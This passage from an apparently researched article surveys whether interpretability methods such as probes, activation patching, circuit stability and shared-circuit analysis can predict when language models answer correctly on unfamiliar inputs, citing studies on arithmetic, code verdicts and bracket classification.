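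Finding a variable that controls the answer isn't enough to predict success, either. In some early layers, patching controlled the answer almost perfectly, but the activity there predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes these variables whether or not it then answers correctly. Researchers therefore have to check the step that tends to fail.

The scores also rank individual answers without measuring how often the model is right overall. A model that was right 91% of the time and one that was right 30% of the time could both have an AUC of 0.856. Assuming bell-curve distributions, as in the calculation for injected concepts, a threshold that caught 80% of the errors in lira would also flag about 25% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions with 90 errors, it would flag 72 errors and about 228 correct answers.

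Testing the model on 1,000 lira questions would estimate its accuracy to within about two percentage points, without any knowledge of the mechanism. But the estimate wouldn't help anyone decide which new, unchecked answers to trust.

### Tests on larger models

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether they were correct, and the researchers tried to predict which of these verdicts were right. They trained their predictors on one programming language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another.

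For the Qwen model, value probing had an AUC 0.09 higher than confidence when the language changed, and on average 0.04 higher than the best method that ignored causal roles. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly better than the others. None of the predictors reliably predicted verdicts when Campos and colleagues moved them between a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and one of practical tasks that use software libraries.

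This is much weaker evidence than the price task provides, perhaps because the researchers knew less about the mechanism. They assumed only that the model forms an internal verdict before it answers. They did not know how it works out whether a program is correct, the step where it presumably makes most of its errors.

Probes chosen without detailed knowledge of the mechanism can still work on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model mixes up who has which obligation in a prompt. The researchers fitted the probe once and didn't refit it when they changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the number of competing items. In all six models, it still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did.

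### Circuit stability

Another approach is to compare the circuits a model uses for different parts of a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues that a model with a general method should use much the same circuit throughout. A model that needs a different circuit for each number length, for instance, will eventually fail at some length.

Sun gives every connection in the model a degree of importance, instead of counting it as inside or outside the circuit:

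importance of a connection = average loss with the connection ablated − average loss of the intact model

Loss measures error, so important connections have high values. Sun ranks the connections separately for each part of the task and compares the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If three connections rank A, B, C for one part and A, C, B for another, the correlation is 0.5.

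The circuit's stability is the average correlation between two randomly chosen parts of the task. A model is ε-circuit stable if this average exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

To test the idea on addition, Sun gave Gemma-2-2B sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, covering all 64 combinations of lengths. The circuits fell into about five groups when the threshold for equivalence was a correlation of 0.6. Sums with the longer number first were in different groups from sums with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the answer. Accuracy often differed too. The model got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47% in the reverse order.

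But different circuits didn't always mean different accuracy. The model got 69% of sums right when an eight-digit number came before a one-digit number and 71% in the reverse order. Accuracy also varied among sums with equivalent circuits. Sums of two numbers of equal length formed a single group, but accuracy fell from 95% for one-digit numbers to 22% for eight-digit numbers. Sun found that accuracy declined smoothly within groups, as one would expect if the model reuses the same imperfect steps and its errors accumulate. Between groups, accuracy could drop suddenly, for example from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% when the second number had seven digits.

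A second experiment shows that a more stable circuit isn't always better. Adding brackets to "not True" doesn't change its value, but a small model called phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, which was appropriate here, and its performance changed much less. Researchers therefore need to know whether a good method would treat two cases alike before they can interpret a change of circuit between them.

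In a third experiment, asking two larger models to reason step by step about sports made their circuits more similar across groups of questions and improved their accuracy. Because Sun divided the questions into groups at random, the greater similarity shows only that the measured circuits varied less from sample to sample, not that the models treated different kinds of question alike.

Circuit stability has a practical drawback as a predictor of success, because its definition requires questions with known answers from every part of the task, and someone who has those can measure the model's accuracy directly. It is more useful for explaining why accuracy drops where it does.

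### Arithmetic in words

Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, and asked whether reuse of a circuit could predict success on related tasks. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same arithmetic problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

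To find a model's circuit for arithmetic written in digits, the researchers gave it pairs such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference between its two answers, and kept the top 1%. Then they gave it "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" and added up the contributions of those neurons. The method uses only the answers the model gives, so it doesn't require the correct answer.

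Models tended to do better at sums written in English words when their circuits for those sums overlapped more with their circuits for sums written in digits (a correlation of 0.75). The circuit also predicted success on individual sums, with a median correlation of 0.38 for English, 0.32 for Spanish and 0.29 for Italian. Patching the neurons, instead of estimating their effects, gave similar results and worked much better than patching random neurons.

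A simpler signal predicted correctness at least as well as the circuit did. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared the circuit with two trained probes and two measures of the model's uncertainty. One uncertainty measure, the spread of the model's probabilities for the next token, accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness for English and 20.4% for Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for the circuit. The circuit still added information that the other measures lacked, and it matched or beat the probes in all three languages.

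### When the mechanism is missing

How much the circuit for figures contributed to a sum in words predicted failure better than success. The model almost always got the sum wrong when the circuit contributed little, and did better but still often failed when it contributed a lot. We would expect this if the circuit does a necessary part of the calculation and other parts can go wrong.

Failure was easy to predict partly because the task is hard. A rule that always predicted failure on the Italian sums would be right about 93% of the time for a typical model. The English results are more informative because models got over a third of the English sums right.

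Whether a missing mechanism means failure depends on what else the model can do. If M is the event that the mechanism runs:

chance of success = P(M) × P(success if M) + P(not M) × P(success if not M)

The absence of a mechanism is good evidence that a model will fail only when the model has little chance of succeeding without it. For sums written in words, that chance seems to be close to zero. For GPT-2 small with its name movers ablated, it is large because of the backup heads. It can also be large when researchers have an incomplete account of the model's method. The three-step procedure for indirect object identification (IOI) turned out to be incomplete in this way on prompts that repeat both names.

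Redundancy can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same result on every training string. The first accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to nest properly. Strings like ")(" satisfy only the first rule, so they show which rule a model learned.

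All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then made every attention head spread its attention evenly, which lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. An ablation that does no harm in the usual test is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism doesn't matter elsewhere.

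Some one-layer models judged the unfamiliar strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues think the rule comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which the models suppress on familiar strings. If so, researchers who looked only for mechanisms at work on familiar strings would have missed the one that determined the models' answers on unfamiliar ones.

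The same experiment shows that a mechanism can predict a behaviour without causing it. Models with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. But removing the attention pattern from the most common type of such head made models follow the rule more often. The pattern seems to be a sign that a model has learned about nesting, even though it interferes with following the rule. Because this prediction covers a whole class of inputs, it is a better guide to the extent of an ability than a score for a single answer. But it depended on comparing many models trained on the same task, which researchers can't easily do with large language models.

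### The causal hierarchy

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that findings often fail to carry over because researchers draw stronger conclusions than their kind of evidence allows. They apply a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a model's refusals as the example:

| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
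|---|---|---|
| Observation: activity in a layer differs between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | The layer produces refusal |
| Intervention: changing that activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new kinds of prompt |
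| Counterfactual: a particular change would have made the model refuse one prompt that it answered | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work on other prompts |

Most ablation and patching results are averages over a set of prompts, so they depend on which prompts are in the set. Suppose ablating a head makes a model fail on every price in dollars and on none in lira. In a set of 90 dollar prompts and 10 lira prompts, the model fails on 90%. If the proportions are reversed, it fails on 10%. We can't predict from either figure what would happen with prices in yen.

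Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, a paper describes a patching result as "the" circuit for a task.

Some researchers regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This may be too pessimistic for simple claims about activity inside a network, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, change one number inside the network the second time, and compare the results. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed, since later components may respond to the change, and to know whether the number represents the concept in the claim.

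Counterfactual simulation answers part of the criticism because it tests the model's state on each new question instead of relying on an average effect from old ones. However, researchers have checked the link between a high score and a right answer only under certain changes. The link held well when a currency sign changed but poorly when one set of coding problems replaced another. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance when a result should carry over, which those running the prediction studies can't yet do. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of when the relationship they found should hold.

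On the other hand, the bracket experiment shows that causal evidence isn't always necessary for prediction. Researchers can predict whether a model will succeed on a new input from something that correlates with success, as long as the correlation holds. Causal evidence matters more when they want to know why the correlation holds or what would break it.

### Comparison with reading the output

Researchers may learn little more from a model's internal activity than from its output. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that finds unexpected behaviour and tests its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

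The researchers then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activity, such as a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

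The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the conversation. One tool, which puts the model's activity into words, described that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't count against counterfactual simulation, but it does suggest that general descriptions of a model's activity are a poor substitute for a specific, tested mechanism.

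Anyone with access to the model could also have found the right answer by running the edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues point out on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that developers mostly use these tools for questions that can't be checked this way, such as what a model believed when it broke a rule. The tools may do better on those questions, but this is hard to confirm.

A competition announced in July 2026, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), tests prediction on harder problems. Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different side lengths for a triangle. The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe of its internal activity was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), hardly better than guessing. A classifier based on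 the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning was right 69% of the time.
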